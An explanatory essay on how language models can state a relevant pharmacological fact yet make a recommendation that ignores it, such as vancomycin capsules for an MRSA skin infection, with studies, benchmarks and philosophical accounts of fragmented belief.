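# Facts a language model states but does not use: drug recommendations and other safety decisions

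## A drug recommended in the wrong form

Patients and clinicians ask large language models medical questions, and the models can often recall the relevant pharmacology correctly. In one kind of error, a model states a relevant fact and then makes a recommendation that the fact counts against. The knowledge-use gap is the difference between what a model gets right when someone asks it directly and what it acts on when it makes a decision.

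Most of the published evidence on this error comes from medicine, where a reader can check a recommendation against official documents that describe what each drug does. The error could occur wherever a general fact should limit a particular decision.

### Vancomycin for a skin infection

In a constructed case, a user describes a spreading skin infection on the leg, says a laboratory found MRSA in it, and asks which antibiotic would treat it. MRSA is a form of the common bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists methicillin and many related antibiotics. The model names vancomycin, which works against MRSA, and states that doctors mainly inject it for infections of this kind, but then recommends vancomycin capsules.

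The choice of drug is defensible. Guidelines from the Infectious Diseases Society of America include vancomycin as a first-line option for MRSA in skin and soft-tissue infections, according to *Utilizing the Patient Care Process to Minimize the Risk of Vancomycin-Associated Nephrotoxicity*. The note about injection is also correct. The label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for one vancomycin injection (*Highlights of Prescribing Information*, revised June 2026) lists skin infections among the product's uses and allows it to be given only into a vein. Only the last step of the reply is wrong, because the capsules would pass through the patient's gut and leave the leg untreated.

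The FDA glossary defines a drug's dosage form as its physical form, such as a tablet, a capsule or an injectable. The route is how the drug enters the body, such as by mouth, into a vein or onto the skin. Systemic absorption is how much of the drug then reaches the bloodstream and so the whole body. A swallowed drug has to cross the gut wall to reach the bloodstream, and most swallowed vancomycin does not cross it.

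The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Vancocin, a brand of vancomycin capsule (December 2021), gives measurements of where the swallowed drug goes. Volunteers took seven doses of 250 mg, eight hours apart. Their blood contained no detectable vancomycin and their urine at most 0.76% of the drug, while most stool samples held more than 100 mg per kilogram. Patients with normal kidneys who took 2 g a day for diarrhoea due to *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium, had over 3,100 mg per kilogram in their stools and under 1 microgram per millilitre in their blood serum. By weight, the concentration in their stools was roughly three thousand times higher or more. An infection inside the gut needs the drug there, and the capsules treat two such infections. Swallowed Vancocin is not effective for other types of infection, according to the label.

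A clearer example is a vancomycin liquid that hospitals can prepare from the same bottle for intravenous or oral use. According to the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for that liquid (August 2021), it treats skin infections when given intravenously, but the oral route is not approved for them "because it is not effective". The liquid treats *C. difficile* diarrhoea only when swallowed.

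Some patients with an inflamed gut are an exception to the rule about absorption and absorb a significant amount of vancomycin. The capsule label carries a warning that doctors may need to monitor these patients' blood levels of the drug because of possible side effects, but the capsules are still not a treatment for skin infections.

A skin infection is not a contraindication to vancomycin capsules. US federal labelling regulations (eCFR) reserve the contraindications heading for situations in which the risk of using a drug clearly outweighs any possible benefit. The capsule label lists only one, allergy to vancomycin. It puts infections outside the gut under limitations of use, so a program that checked the capsules against the patient's contraindications would find nothing wrong. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), which compares language models with clinical pharmacists at reviewing prescriptions,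 also lists inappropriate dosage form or route separately from contraindicated use among its fourteen categories of prescription error.

### The argument as a graph

A small graph shows where the vancomycin reply goes wrong. Each node is a claim, and each edge is an inference from one claim to another.

| From this claim | For this reason | To this claim | In the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has an MRSA skin infection | Vancomycin works against MRSA | Vancomycin is a candidate | Yes |
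| Vancomycin is a candidate | (no reason) | Recommend vancomycin capsules | Yes |
| Doctors usually inject vancomycin for such infections | Because the gut does not absorb it | Capsules will not treat this patient | No |
| Capsules will not treat this patient | The patient needs a drug that reaches the skin | Do not recommend capsules | No |

The note about injection has a node because it appears in the reply, but no edge leaves that node, so deleting the note would not affect the rest of the argument. The reply lacks a bridging inference, the step that connects a general fact to the case at hand. Here, the inference is that the drug is usually injected because the gut does not absorb it, so capsules will not treat this patient.

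The argument fails without its middle part, which is easy to skip. A drug that doctors usually inject may still work when swallowed. *Oral vs IV antibiotics* (Therapeutics Initiative, 2025) explains that for many common bacterial infections, antibiotics taken by mouth work as well as an intravenous drip and may do less harm. A doctor may choose a drip because the patient is vomiting, for example, but capsules could still work in someone who isn't. If the gut absorbs an antibiotic well, "usually injected" could describe hospital custom, and recommending capsules right after saying so could be sound.

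The vancomycin case depends on the fact about absorption. This is a governing fact, meaning that the correct answer would change if the fact were different. Whether a fact governs a given model's answer has to be tested, usually by changing the fact and checking whether the recommendation changes. We can't tell from the reply whether the model lacked this fact or had learned it and left it out, because the reply would be the same either way.

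*RxEval* (2026), a test of medication recommendation, uses a similar notation in its prompt for annotating real prescriptions as chains of steps. Each chain covers one drug with its dose and route. Each step has fields for a fact from the patient's record, the fact's source, the earlier steps it depends on, and what it implies in combination with them. General pharmacology has no separate field, so it has to go in the last one. An annotator who tried to justify the capsules in this format would have to write down what the skin infection implies for the route, and would probably notice the problem while doing so.

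The graph describes the argument in the reply, not the network that produced the reply, so we should not expect to find four nodes with a missing arrow inside the model.

### How a model produces such a reply

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. The token at position *t* comes from the distribution P(*x*ₜ | prompt, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), where the *x*'s are the tokens of the reply.

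Because a language model's output is partly random, the same question can receive different answers on different runs. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) shows two responses to the same prompt about a high dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient with severe kidney disease. Only one identifies the contraindication.

The formula also shows that every token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just produced. When the network computes the probability of "capsules", the preceding text already includes the note about injection. The note can influence the choice, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will. "Capsules" might still be likely because so many antibiotic recommendations in ordinary writing are for drugs taken by mouth. This is a guess about an invented case, but it illustrates how a model can state a true fact and then make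 a bad recommendation without malfunctioning.

A language model gets facts from the prompt and from its training. The prompt may mention the infected leg or the laboratory result, or include a document that the user pastes in. During training, a developer's software adjusts the network's numbers until it predicts very large quantities of text well. A stored fact is one that the model learned in training and can produce when someone asks for it directly. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* distinguishes between having learned a fact and being able to produce it. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the training text. It *knows* the fact if it can correctly answer differently worded versions of a question about it. A model might thus complete a textbook sentence about vancomycin and the gut, yet fail when a user asks about the same thing in other words.

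Training text also covers drug facts unevenly. General prose names a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, according to *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026), but the FDA label does not have this imbalance. If a user pastes the capsule label into the prompt, the model can read the sentence about other types of infection instead of having to recall it.

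A stated fact is one the model writes in the reply being examined. In the example, the note about injection is a stated fact. The reply does not state the fact about absorption, which the model may or may not have stored.

Many current models also produce written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the final answer and that the answer depends on. Depending on the product, a user may see all of it, a summary or nothing. The vancomycin note could appear in the reasoning or the answer. If it appears only in reasoning that the product hides, the user receives a recommendation of capsules with no sign that the model wrote anything about injections. A model can also use a fact without writing it in its reasoning, or write one there that makes no difference to the answer.

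### A published counterpart

The closest published description of the vancomycin error is in *Evaluation of ChatGPT Performance on Emergency Medicine Board Examination Questions* (Pastrak, Kajitani and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4 in February and March 2024 on 598 practice questions for the American specialist examination. The standard version answered 480 correctly. The paper classed 95 of the 118 wrong responses (80.5%) as logical errors, meaning the response identified the relevant information but did not use it to reach the right answer. In one example, a patient is too busy to keep up with acne creams. GPT-4's response mentions this but still selects a daily treatment over a less frequent one.

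Another 16 responses were informational errors, in which the model missed a crucial detail. In the example given, the model recommended the contraceptive pill to a woman who had had deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein), a history of which is a contraindication to the pill.

The question stated the acne patient's difficulty, so the model only had to read it and apply it. The vancomycin case requires more, because the model has to recall from training the fact that connects injections to capsules. Logical errors made up 80.5% of the mistakes and about 16% of all the answers, but GPT-4 is now an old model, so neither number is a guide to present systems.

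The researchers also built a custom version of GPT-4 with a large deck of emergency-medicine flashcards. It answered 481 questions correctly, one more than the standard version, and logical errors still accounted for 75.2% of its mistakes. This could be because the trouble lay mostly in using facts, or because the flashcards repeated things GPT-4 had already learned. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

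### The effect of the correct note

If the vancomycin reply had recommended capsules without the note, it would be just as wrong, but a pharmacist or a well-read patient might question the recommendation. The note makes the reply look as if someone had weighed the injection against the patient's convenience and chosen capsules. A reader who checks the note will find that it is true, and may therefore trust the sentence after it more.

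The reply's tone also gives the reader no sign that it is wrong. Mahmud Omar, a research scientist at Mount Sinai Medical Center, told Live Science, in *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, that an unsure doctor will hedge or order another test, but a language model delivers a wrong answer with "the exact same confidence as the right one". Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, in *User Beware*, found something similar when they asked freely available models for antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury who were on continuous kidney replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis. The recommendations varied widely between attempts. They were presented confidently, with little reasoning about how the body absorbs and clears the drug, which the vancomycin reply also leaves out.

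In an article for Duke University's medical school, Spivey reports a researcher's common advice to go over medical information from a chatbot with an expert in the field before taking any significant action. Checking each sentence separately would not catch this type of error, because the note about injection would pass, and so would a statement that vancomycin comes in capsules. The expert would find the mistake by asking why doctors inject the drug.

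## What counts as a missing link

The reply recommending vancomycin capsules contains a true fact that has no effect on its conclusion, but that alone doesn't make the reply wrong. Doctors also mention true facts that shouldn't change a recommendation, such as the chance of an upset stomach. To tell which unused facts are errors, it helps to distinguish the stages a fact can reach between a model's training and its answer.

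### From stored fact to answer

| Stage | What it involves | Vancomycin example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | The model learned the fact in training and can produce it when someone asks for it | Asked directly, the model answers that the gut barely absorbs vancomycin |
| Recalled | The question at hand brings the fact up, whether or not the model writes it down | A question about a leg infection brings up how doctors give the drug |
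| Stated | The model writes the fact in its reasoning or its answer | "Doctors mainly inject vancomycin for these infections" |
| Applied | A bridging inference connects the fact to the case | Capsules would not treat this patient |
| Weighed | The model sets the result against other reasons | Capsules are more convenient, but they would do nothing for the leg |
| Governing | The answer depends on the fact | The model rejects capsules, and would consider them if the gut absorbed the drug |

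These stages classify behaviour, and a network does not have to compute them in this order or as separate steps. A fact can also skip stages. For example, a fact that the user supplies in the prompt does not have to come from storage, and a fact can determine the answer without the model ever writing it down. In the vancomycin reply, the note about injection reaches only the third stage. The fact about absorption may not have got past storage, if the model stored it at all.

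A fact can be weighed and still not determine the answer. Suppose two antibiotics would both cure a patient, and the doctor notes that one tastes unpleasant but picks it because it is cheaper. The doctor would have made the same choice if the drug had tasted fine, but did not ignore the taste, only decided that the price mattered more.

### The definition

A recommendation has a missing link when the model states a fact that is decisive for safety but would have given the same answer without that fact. A fact is decisive for safety when the fact, the reason behind it and the details of the case together rule out what the model recommends. Safety here includes the harm of leaving an illness untreated, which is the main danger with the capsules.

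Each of the three conditions excludes a different kind of case. The model must state the fact, which excludes bad answers from a model that never learned any pharmacology. The fact must be decisive, which excludes the doctor who put up with the unpleasant taste. The condition that the answer stays the same excludes misjudgement, in which the fact did pull the model away from a bad recommendation but too weakly to prevent it.

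Since a model's output is partly random, "the same answer" means about the same probability of giving it. Let *p* be the probability that the model recommends capsules for the leg infection, and *q* the probability that it recommends them in an imaginary case where the gut absorbs vancomycin well and everything else is the same. If the model uses the fact about absorption to choose its answer, *p* is close to zero and *q* is much higher. If the link is missing, *p* is high and *q* is about the same. A model with *p* at 60% and *q* at 90% is in between, because the fact affects its answer but most patients would still get the wrong advice. No sharp line separates that model from one with a missing link, and a single reply isn't enough to estimate either probability.

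Even when a model's recommendation is correct, it may not have used a fact it stated. A model might write the note about injection and recommend the injection, but be just as likely to recommend it if the gut absorbed vancomycin well. This patient would get suitable advice by luck, but the same model could wrongly recommend an injection for a patient with *C. difficile* diarrhoea, which vancomycin treats only when swallowed.

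### Inability and lapse

Two models could write the same vancomycin reply for different reasons. We can call the failure an inability if the model cannot make the bridging inference even when asked, and a lapse if it can but did not on this occasion.

Two follow-up questions, each asked in a fresh conversation, would help to tell a lapse from an inability. The first is whether the gut absorbs vancomycin, and the second is whether swallowed vancomycin would treat a skin infection. A model that answers both correctly can make the inference, so its original reply was a lapse. A model that answers only the first correctly has the necessary fact but cannot connect it to the case. A model that gets both wrong lacks the fact as well as the inference, even though its original reply contained a true statement about injections. This is also an inability, but it comes from not knowing the reason behind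 the note.

The second question is a limited test because it puts the drug, the route and the infection side by side, which is much of what the original reply failed to do. A right answer shows that the model can make the inference once someone has pointed to it, but not that it would have looked for it unprompted. An experiment described below found that people also differ in whether they look for such inferences unprompted.

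### Why the recommendation is an error

The argument against the capsules has four premises.

1. The stated fact is true: doctors mainly use this drug in another form for this kind of illness.
2. The reason for the usual form applies to this patient.
3. No stronger reason outweighs it.
4. The answer gives no justification for making an exception.

If the first three premises hold, the recommendation is wrong whatever else the reply contains. The fourth premise identifies the kind of mistake. If the reply included an argument for the capsules on the grounds that a needle would distress the patient, the advice would still be bad, but the mistake would lie in how the injection was weighed, since it had been considered. Without such an argument, nothing in the reply connects the note to the recommendation.

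All four hold for vancomycin and the infected leg. The note about injection is true, and the reason for it applies because a leg infection needs a drug that the blood can carry there. Little of the swallowed drug built up in the blood even in five people without kidneys, the organs that normally clear vancomycin. According to the FDA label for the capsules, they took 2 g of it by mouth for 16 days. Three had no measurable vancomycin in their blood, and the other two had at most 0.66 micrograms per millilitre. None of them had inflammatory bowel disease, which can let more of the drug through.

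No other consideration outweighs the reason against the capsules. Fear of needles, the cost of a hospital visit and the patient's preference are good reasons to look for a different antibiotic that works when swallowed, but they cannot justify capsules that would not treat the infection. The reply also contains no justification for them.

The argument fails if the infection is in the bowel, because its premise about the patient is then false. Vancomycin capsules are approved for enterocolitis, an inflammation of the bowel, when it is caused by *Staphylococcus aureus*, including methicillin-resistant strains. Injected vancomycin does not work for this illness, according to the same label. Because the drug does not cross the gut wall, the capsules keep it where the infection is. A model could truthfully write that doctors mainly inject vancomycin for MRSA and still be right to recommend capsules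 for a patient with MRSA in the bowel. The fact about absorption thus rules out capsules for a leg infection and supports them for a bowel infection, while the note about injection is the same in both replies.

### Minoxidil tablets for hair loss

A harder case is minoxidil, a drug that widens blood vessels and promotes hair growth. A model might write that people mainly apply minoxidil to the scalp for hair loss, and then recommend low-dose tablets. On the surface, this reply follows the same pattern as the one about vancomycin.

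The note is true. *Veradermics' oral hair-loss drug shown to boost hair growth in late-stage study* (Sneha S K, Reuters, October 2026) describes minoxidil for hair loss as a treatment that men and women currently apply to the scalp. The tablets are approved for high blood pressure, and Pfizer's *Loniten* label reserves them for people whose condition has not responded adequately to the maximum doses of a diuretic and two other drugs. The label warns that the tablets can cause fluid to collect around the heart and may worsen angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart muscle).

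The reason for minoxidil's usual form is also sound. A tablet exposes the whole body to the drug and can affect the heart and circulation, as *O nouă pastilă împotriva căderii părului dă rezultate promițătoare* (Moise, 2026) explains. Everyone who swallows minoxidil faces this risk to some degree. But vancomycin is injected because capsules would not work, whereas the reason against minoxidil tablets is a risk, which other considerations sometimes outweigh.

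Doctors prescribe minoxidil tablets for hair loss off-label, a use that the drug's approval does not cover. *Low-Dose Oral Minoxidil Initiation for Patients With Hair Loss* (2025) describes how 43 dermatologists from 12 countries sought agreement on how to prescribe them. They used a modified Delphi process, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds and the organisers revise the statements between rounds. A statement passed if at least 70% of the panel agreed or strongly agreed with it. After four rounds, 76 statements had passed, including some on who might benefit, adult and adolescent doses, contraindications and monitoring. Jennifer Fu, one of the senior authors, told The Hospitalist that 27 of them had reached at least 90% agreement after two rounds.

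"Low dose" means 0.625 to 5 mg a day, according to epocrates' *Oral minoxidil for hair loss* (2025), a synopsis for clinicians. According to a summary by LinksMedicus, the panel also agreed that tablets may be preferable when the scalp product causes irritation, is cosmetically unacceptable to the patient or has not worked, or when extra hair growth elsewhere on the body would be welcome.

Agreement among specialists who already prescribe a treatment is weaker evidence than a large trial, and the panel acknowledged that large trials were lacking. It did not settle how well the tablets work compared with the scalp product, or how safe they are over the long term. It could not agree on how to adjust the dose over time, or on doses for children under 12.

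A large trial has since reported results for a different tablet. The American company Veradermics gave 536 men with mild to moderate pattern hair loss either a placebo or a slow-release minoxidil pill. Moise reports that after six months, not counting very fine hairs, men taking 8.5 mg once a day had gained 28.6 hairs per square centimetre, those taking 8.5 mg twice a day had gained 36.4, and those on placebo had gained 6.6. The company linked no serious side effects to the drug, according to S K. US regulators had not approved the pill for hair loss when Moise wrote in late October 2026.

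The trial is strong evidence that minoxidil taken by mouth can grow hair. It is weaker evidence about the low-dose tablets that dermatologists now prescribe, because both of its daily doses were above the panel's range and the new pill releases the drug differently. Men on the new pill did better than men on placebo, but this doesn't show how they would have done on a scalp product.

The third premise, that there is no stronger reason to depart from the usual form, holds for some hair-loss patients but not others. It could well hold for someone with angina. But a dermatologist might reasonably prescribe tablets to someone with a healthy heart whose scalp reacts badly to the topical product. A model that recommended tablets to that patient and mentioned the scalp reaction and the need for monitoring would be making a justified exception. If it mentioned neither, the recommendation might still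 be right, but a reader couldn't tell, and the model might have been just as likely to recommend tablets to the person with angina.

A note about a drug's usual form is therefore a reason to check a recommendation, but not enough to reject it. A program that treated injection as vancomycin's usual form and blocked every other form would stop the capsules for the leg infection, but it would also stop them for MRSA in the bowel, where the injection would fail. Anyone checking the recommendation has to determine why the drug is usually given in that form and whether that reason applies to the patient.

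### Errors that look similar

A model that has never learned how doctors give vancomycin will usually recommend capsules without the note about injection. The note shows that the model has learned some of the relevant pharmacology, though perhaps not why the drug is injected.

A model can reason soundly from an invented fact and still give bad advice. Suppose it claims that modern capsules deliver vancomycin into the bloodstream and recommends them for the leg infection. The recommendation follows from the claim, and anyone who looked up the claim would find that it is false. Checking each sentence of the original vancomycin reply would reveal only one error, the recommendation itself.

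A routine caveat is a true statement that should not change the answer. According to the FDA label, 17% of patients in trials of vancomycin capsules for *C. difficile* diarrhoea had nausea. A model that mentions nausea and then recommends the capsules for that illness has made no mistake. The same caveat can become decisive if the patient could not tolerate nausea. If the patient had already told the model that they could keep nothing down, the model would need to address that risk in its answer.

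Hesitation is harder to classify. A model may write that capsules would not reach the infection and that the patient would probably need an injection, but then tell the user to discuss both forms with a doctor. This reply includes the bridging inference but does not commit to a recommendation. That may be appropriate caution from a system that cannot examine the leg, or a habit that makes a clear answer useless. In either case, the reply does not steer the patient towards the capsules.

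In a stranger reply, the model correctly infers and writes that capsules cannot treat this patient, but recommends them anyway. This reply meets all three conditions of the definition if the model would have recommended capsules regardless. The gap is then between the inference and the recommendation, so asking the model to make the inference would not help.

### Whether the model knows the fact

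A model may correctly answer every direct question about vancomycin's absorption, yet recommend vancomycin capsules for a leg infection. It seems odd either to say or to deny that such a model knows the gut barely absorbs the drug. Philosophers and psychologists have dealt with the same puzzle in people.

In *The Aims of Education*, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1929) complained that schools filled children with "inert ideas", which they received without using, testing or combining in new ways. His example was the quadratic equation, which a teacher can drill into pupils who have no reason to solve one. Whitehead thought that using an idea meant relating it to the stream of perceptions, feelings, hopes and desires that makes up a life. Applying that definition to a language model would take some argument. But he also wrote of "inert knowledge", which suggests he thought the pupils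 did know something but were limited in what they could do with it.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, measured how often people fail to use something they have just learned. They gave students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet. Of 50 people who saw no story beforehand, only four thought of this.

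Other students had first memorised a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined to explode under a large force, so the general sends small groups down many roads at once. In the fourth of the five experiments, 27 students learned this story and two irrelevant ones in what they took to be a memory test, then received the tumour puzzle. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, 11 solved it (92%). Of the 15 who were not told this, three solved it (20%), and two of those three had only part of the solution and had not thought of using the stories.

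Memory does not explain the difference. The researchers divided the story into 43 small statements and counted how many each student could recall. The average was about 32 in the group with the hint and 34 in the group without it. Twelve of the 15 students without the hint said it had never occurred to them to use a story.

The fifth experiment was closer to the case of a fact that appears in the middle of a reply. Twenty students worked on the puzzle for ten minutes, stopped to read and write out the story about the general, and then returned to the puzzle. Two had solved it before the story, seven solved it straight after, and six solved it only when the experimenter suggested using the story. Many students had read the useful information while still trying to solve the puzzle but did not connect the two.

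The groups were small, but the wider research shows the same pattern. In Pedone's (2001) summary of it, about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, about 30% solved it with a story and no hint, and roughly another 50% solved it once they received the hint. The students had a harder task than the model, since an army and a hospital have little in common on the surface, whereas the note about injection concerns the same drug the model recommends. The percentages therefore can't tell us how often models fail, but they do show that someone can remember a fact and be able to use it, yet not notice that it applies.

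Some philosophers explain such cases by dividing a person's beliefs into parts. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. Lewis proposed that his beliefs lay in overlapping fragments, and that different fragments "came into action in different situations". He never used all three beliefs at once, so he didn't notice the conflict. When he did put them together, he immediately concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly north-east to south-west.

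On Lewis's account, a person believes something if it is true according to any one fragment. They may therefore not believe a conclusion that needs premises from two disagreeing fragments, even though it follows from what they do believe. The vancomycin reply similarly requires combining the premises that the gut does not absorb the drug and that this patient needs a drug in the blood. Unlike Lewis's beliefs, these premises do not contradict each other. Lewis's fragments were useful to him because they hid a contradiction, but separating the vancomycin premises has no such benefit for a model.

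Later writers extended the idea to beliefs that are consistent. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, applies it to any information that can guide some of a person's behaviour but is not available for every purpose. Elga and Rayo (2019) give the most developed version in *Fragmentation and information access*. They begin with two telephone books that contain the same listings, one sorted by name and the other by number. Only the second lets someone quickly find out who has a given number.

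Human memory can work in the same way. In an example from Elga and Rayo, Jack is asked how he knows his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, and he immediately replies that she is the person in apartment 23-H. But when he is asked who lives in 23-H, he can't say. If we said that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we would wrongly predict his second response, and if we said that he doesn't, we would wrongly predict his first. Elga and Rayo instead describe him with an access table, which lists the information available to him in each kind of situation.

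An access table for a model that had lapsed over vancomycin would look like this:

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Someone asks whether the gut absorbs vancomycin | It absorbs very little |
| Someone asks whether capsules would treat a skin infection | They would not |
| Someone asks which antibiotic to take for an MRSA skin infection | Vancomycin works against MRSA, and doctors mainly inject it |

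The table doesn't describe what happens inside the model. Elga and Rayo intended access tables to be neutral about how a mind works, so that the same terms could describe creatures with very different internal workings. An entry requires only that the information be quickly available, not that it be stored, just as a bookseller can either keep a book in the warehouse or print it on demand. A model that works out a drug's properties from its name could therefore have the same entry as one that learned them from a textbook.

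The drawback of this neutrality is that if every wording of a question gets its own row, the table only lists what the model did and explains nothing. Elga and Rayo recommend rows fine enough to predict behaviour but coarse enough to show a pattern. A useful table for a model would have to predict how the model handles drugs that nobody has asked about yet, for instance that it will usually have the facts about absorption available when answering examination questions but usually lack them when choosing a treatment.

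The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing in 2026 about missing an easy checkmate in chess, agrees that his problem was "one of access, not ignorance", but calls the picture of separate fragments a crude simplification. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes divided beliefs from a rival explanation, limits on how a thinker processes the information it has. A model might have all the pharmacology available in one place but not do enough with it before writing "capsules". An access table would look the same under either explanation.

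The opposite view is that knowledge that never guides action is only verbal. A pupil who can recite that metals expand when heated, but is baffled every time hot water loosens a metal lid, has learned only a sentence. Similarly, the words "vancomycin is poorly absorbed" occur together often enough in medical writing that a model could learn to produce them without being able to use the fact in any other way. A correct exam answer doesn't help a patient who relies on the model's advice if that advice doesn't take the fact into account.

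A moderate version of this view comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whose work Elga and Rayo draw on. He holds that believing something means being disposed to act and react in the ways people ordinarily regard as typical of that belief. In one of his examples, Juliet sincerely argues that intelligence does not differ between races, yet when she helps to choose an office manager, the black applicants never seem to her the most capable, even if they are. Because her judgements of people don't fit the belief she argues for, we can't simply say that she has it or that she lacks it. Someone who fully believed that the gut does not absorb vancomycin would answer the examination question correctly, but would also object if a colleague prescribed capsules for a leg infection and be surprised to find much of the drug in a patient's blood. A model that only answers the question correctly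 has a small part of the belief.

Elga and Rayo accept much of this. They reject the rule that having information available in one situation is enough for believing it, and they would ascribe a belief only if the access table predicts enough of the behaviour that goes with it. But they give a good argument that the information is present before anybody asks for it. Jack gives his neighbour's apartment number instantly, so something about him before the question must explain that, and a description of his mind that leaves it out is missing his memories. By the same reasoning, a model that reliably gives the right answer about absorption, in many different wordings, must already differ in some way from a model that gets it wrong.

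The charge that the knowledge is only verbal also needs some qualification, because everything a model does in a conversation is text, whether it is answering an exam question or recommending a drug. The charge should depend on how far the fact affects what the model writes beyond sentences that repeat it. In an inability, the model can't draw even the next inference from the fact, so the charge seems fair. In a lapse, the model can explain on request why capsules would fail, so it is more accurate to say that it knows the fact but that the fact was unavailable for the decision.

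Not every such lapse is a failure of reasoning. A doctor who misses a remote consequence of two obscure facts is not being irrational. Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, argue that rationality does not require ordinary thinkers to see all the logical consequences of their beliefs, but does require them to be competent at logic and often to follow trains of thought that bring their beliefs together. A thinker who meets that standard would be expected to make the inference about the capsules. It takes one short step from a fact about the gut to a patient whose infection is somewhere else, and the model had just written a sentence about how doctors give the drug.

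## Testing whether a fact is known and whether it is used

As with the vancomycin reply, a wrong recommendation alone doesn't show whether a model lacked the necessary fact or had it and didn't use it. If the model already had the fact, teaching it that fact won't fix the error.

### Paired questions

Researchers try to separate the two failures with paired questions. One question asks for a fact, and the other asks for a decision that depends on it. The model answers them in separate conversations, so that the direct question doesn't act as a reminder. Each pair has four possible outcomes:

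| | Decision right | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct question right** | *a*: known and used | *b*: known but not used |
| **Direct question wrong** | *c*: right by some other route | *d*: not known |

The letters stand for shares of all the pairs, so they add up to 1. The share of direct questions the model gets right is *K* = *a* + *b*, and the share of decisions it gets right is *U* = *a* + *c*. The knowledge-use gap is *K* − *U*, which equals *b* − *c*.

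The gap therefore differs from the share of facts the model knows but does not use unless *c* is zero, which it often won't be. For example, a model might recommend injected vancomycin because textbooks usually mention the injection, even if it can't answer a question about absorption.

If a study publishes only the totals *K* and *U*, readers can calculate only a range for *b*. It is at least *K* − *U*, because *c* can't be negative, and at most the smaller of *K* and 1 − *U* (the share of wrong decisions). Finding the exact value requires matching the two answers for each item.

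### Four kinds of clinical inference

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, from August 2025, applies this method to short texts in the style of clinical trial reports and patient records. The model reads a premise and a statement, then decides whether the premise entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). The researchers wrote ten items in each of four families, with two true-or-false probes for each item. One probe applies the relevant medical knowledge correctly, and the other misapplies it.

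The models tested were o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and the small Llama 3.2 3B, all of which are now old. Each model answered every item ten times when prompted for a direct answer and ten times when prompted for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows averages over models and prompts.

| Family | What the model has to do | Probes right | Main items right |
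|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Notice that a result with no comparison group doesn't show that a drug works | 93% | 46% |
| Compositional grounding | Judge a drug, its dose and the patient's condition together | 96% | 5% |
| Epistemic verification | Check a clinician's diagnosis against the findings | 93% | 24% |
| Risk state abstraction | Consider how harmful an outcome would be as well as how likely | 86% | 9% |

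The abstract gives average accuracies of 91.8% on the probes and 25% on the main items, but the detailed results for the main items average about 21%. Written reasoning raised average accuracy on the main items only from 20% to 23%.

The metformin prompt mentioned earlier is one of the compositional items. A 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Her eGFR, an estimate of how quickly the kidneys filter blood, is 25, and a value below 30 means severe impairment. According to the statement, the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys in the long term. The expected answer is "contradiction", because at this level of kidney function metformin greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

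The true probe states that the dose is contraindicated for that reason, and models consistently agreed. On the main item, however, one response discussed metformin's common uses, doubted that it protects the kidneys and answered "neutral", without mentioning the danger to this patient.

The probe contains the bridging inference, so it has the same limit as the follow-up question about swallowed vancomycin. A right answer suggests that a wrong decision was a lapse, but it doesn't suggest that the model would have identified the danger unprompted.

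The marking is also debatable. The paper defines a contradiction as a case where the premise and the statement cannot both be true. Metformin could lower this woman's blood sugar and still endanger her, so "neutral" is a defensible answer to the question as worded, though it would be poor medical advice. In the causal family, the template's expected answer is "contradiction" when a trial has no comparison group, but the paper's discussion treats "neutral" as correct for one such trial.

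The low scores suggest that the labels matter. Choosing at random among three answers would give a score of about 33%, but the models averaged 21%, so they leaned towards answers the researchers counted as wrong. They gave the same answer to an item in about 87% of repeated attempts. Llama 3.2 3B did worst on the probes overall but best on the risk items, perhaps because its answers were closer to guesses.

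The study has only 40 main items and some doubtful labels, so it can't be used to estimate how often models fail to use what they know. Its better evidence comes from individual cases like the metformin one, where a model accepts a contraindication when someone states it but overlooks it when judging the same patient's treatment.

### Recognising a recommendation and following it

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a far larger test, CPGBench, described in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They used GPT-4o to extract 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 clinical guidelines published since 2015. For each recommendation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it to a patient.

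The researchers tested both detection and adherence on each conversation. For detection, they showed a model the whole conversation and asked it to list any clinical recommendations it contained, along with the titles of the guidelines. For adherence, they cut the conversation off just before the clinician applied the recommendation and had the model write the next reply. GPT-4o then judged whether the reply contained the expected recommendation.

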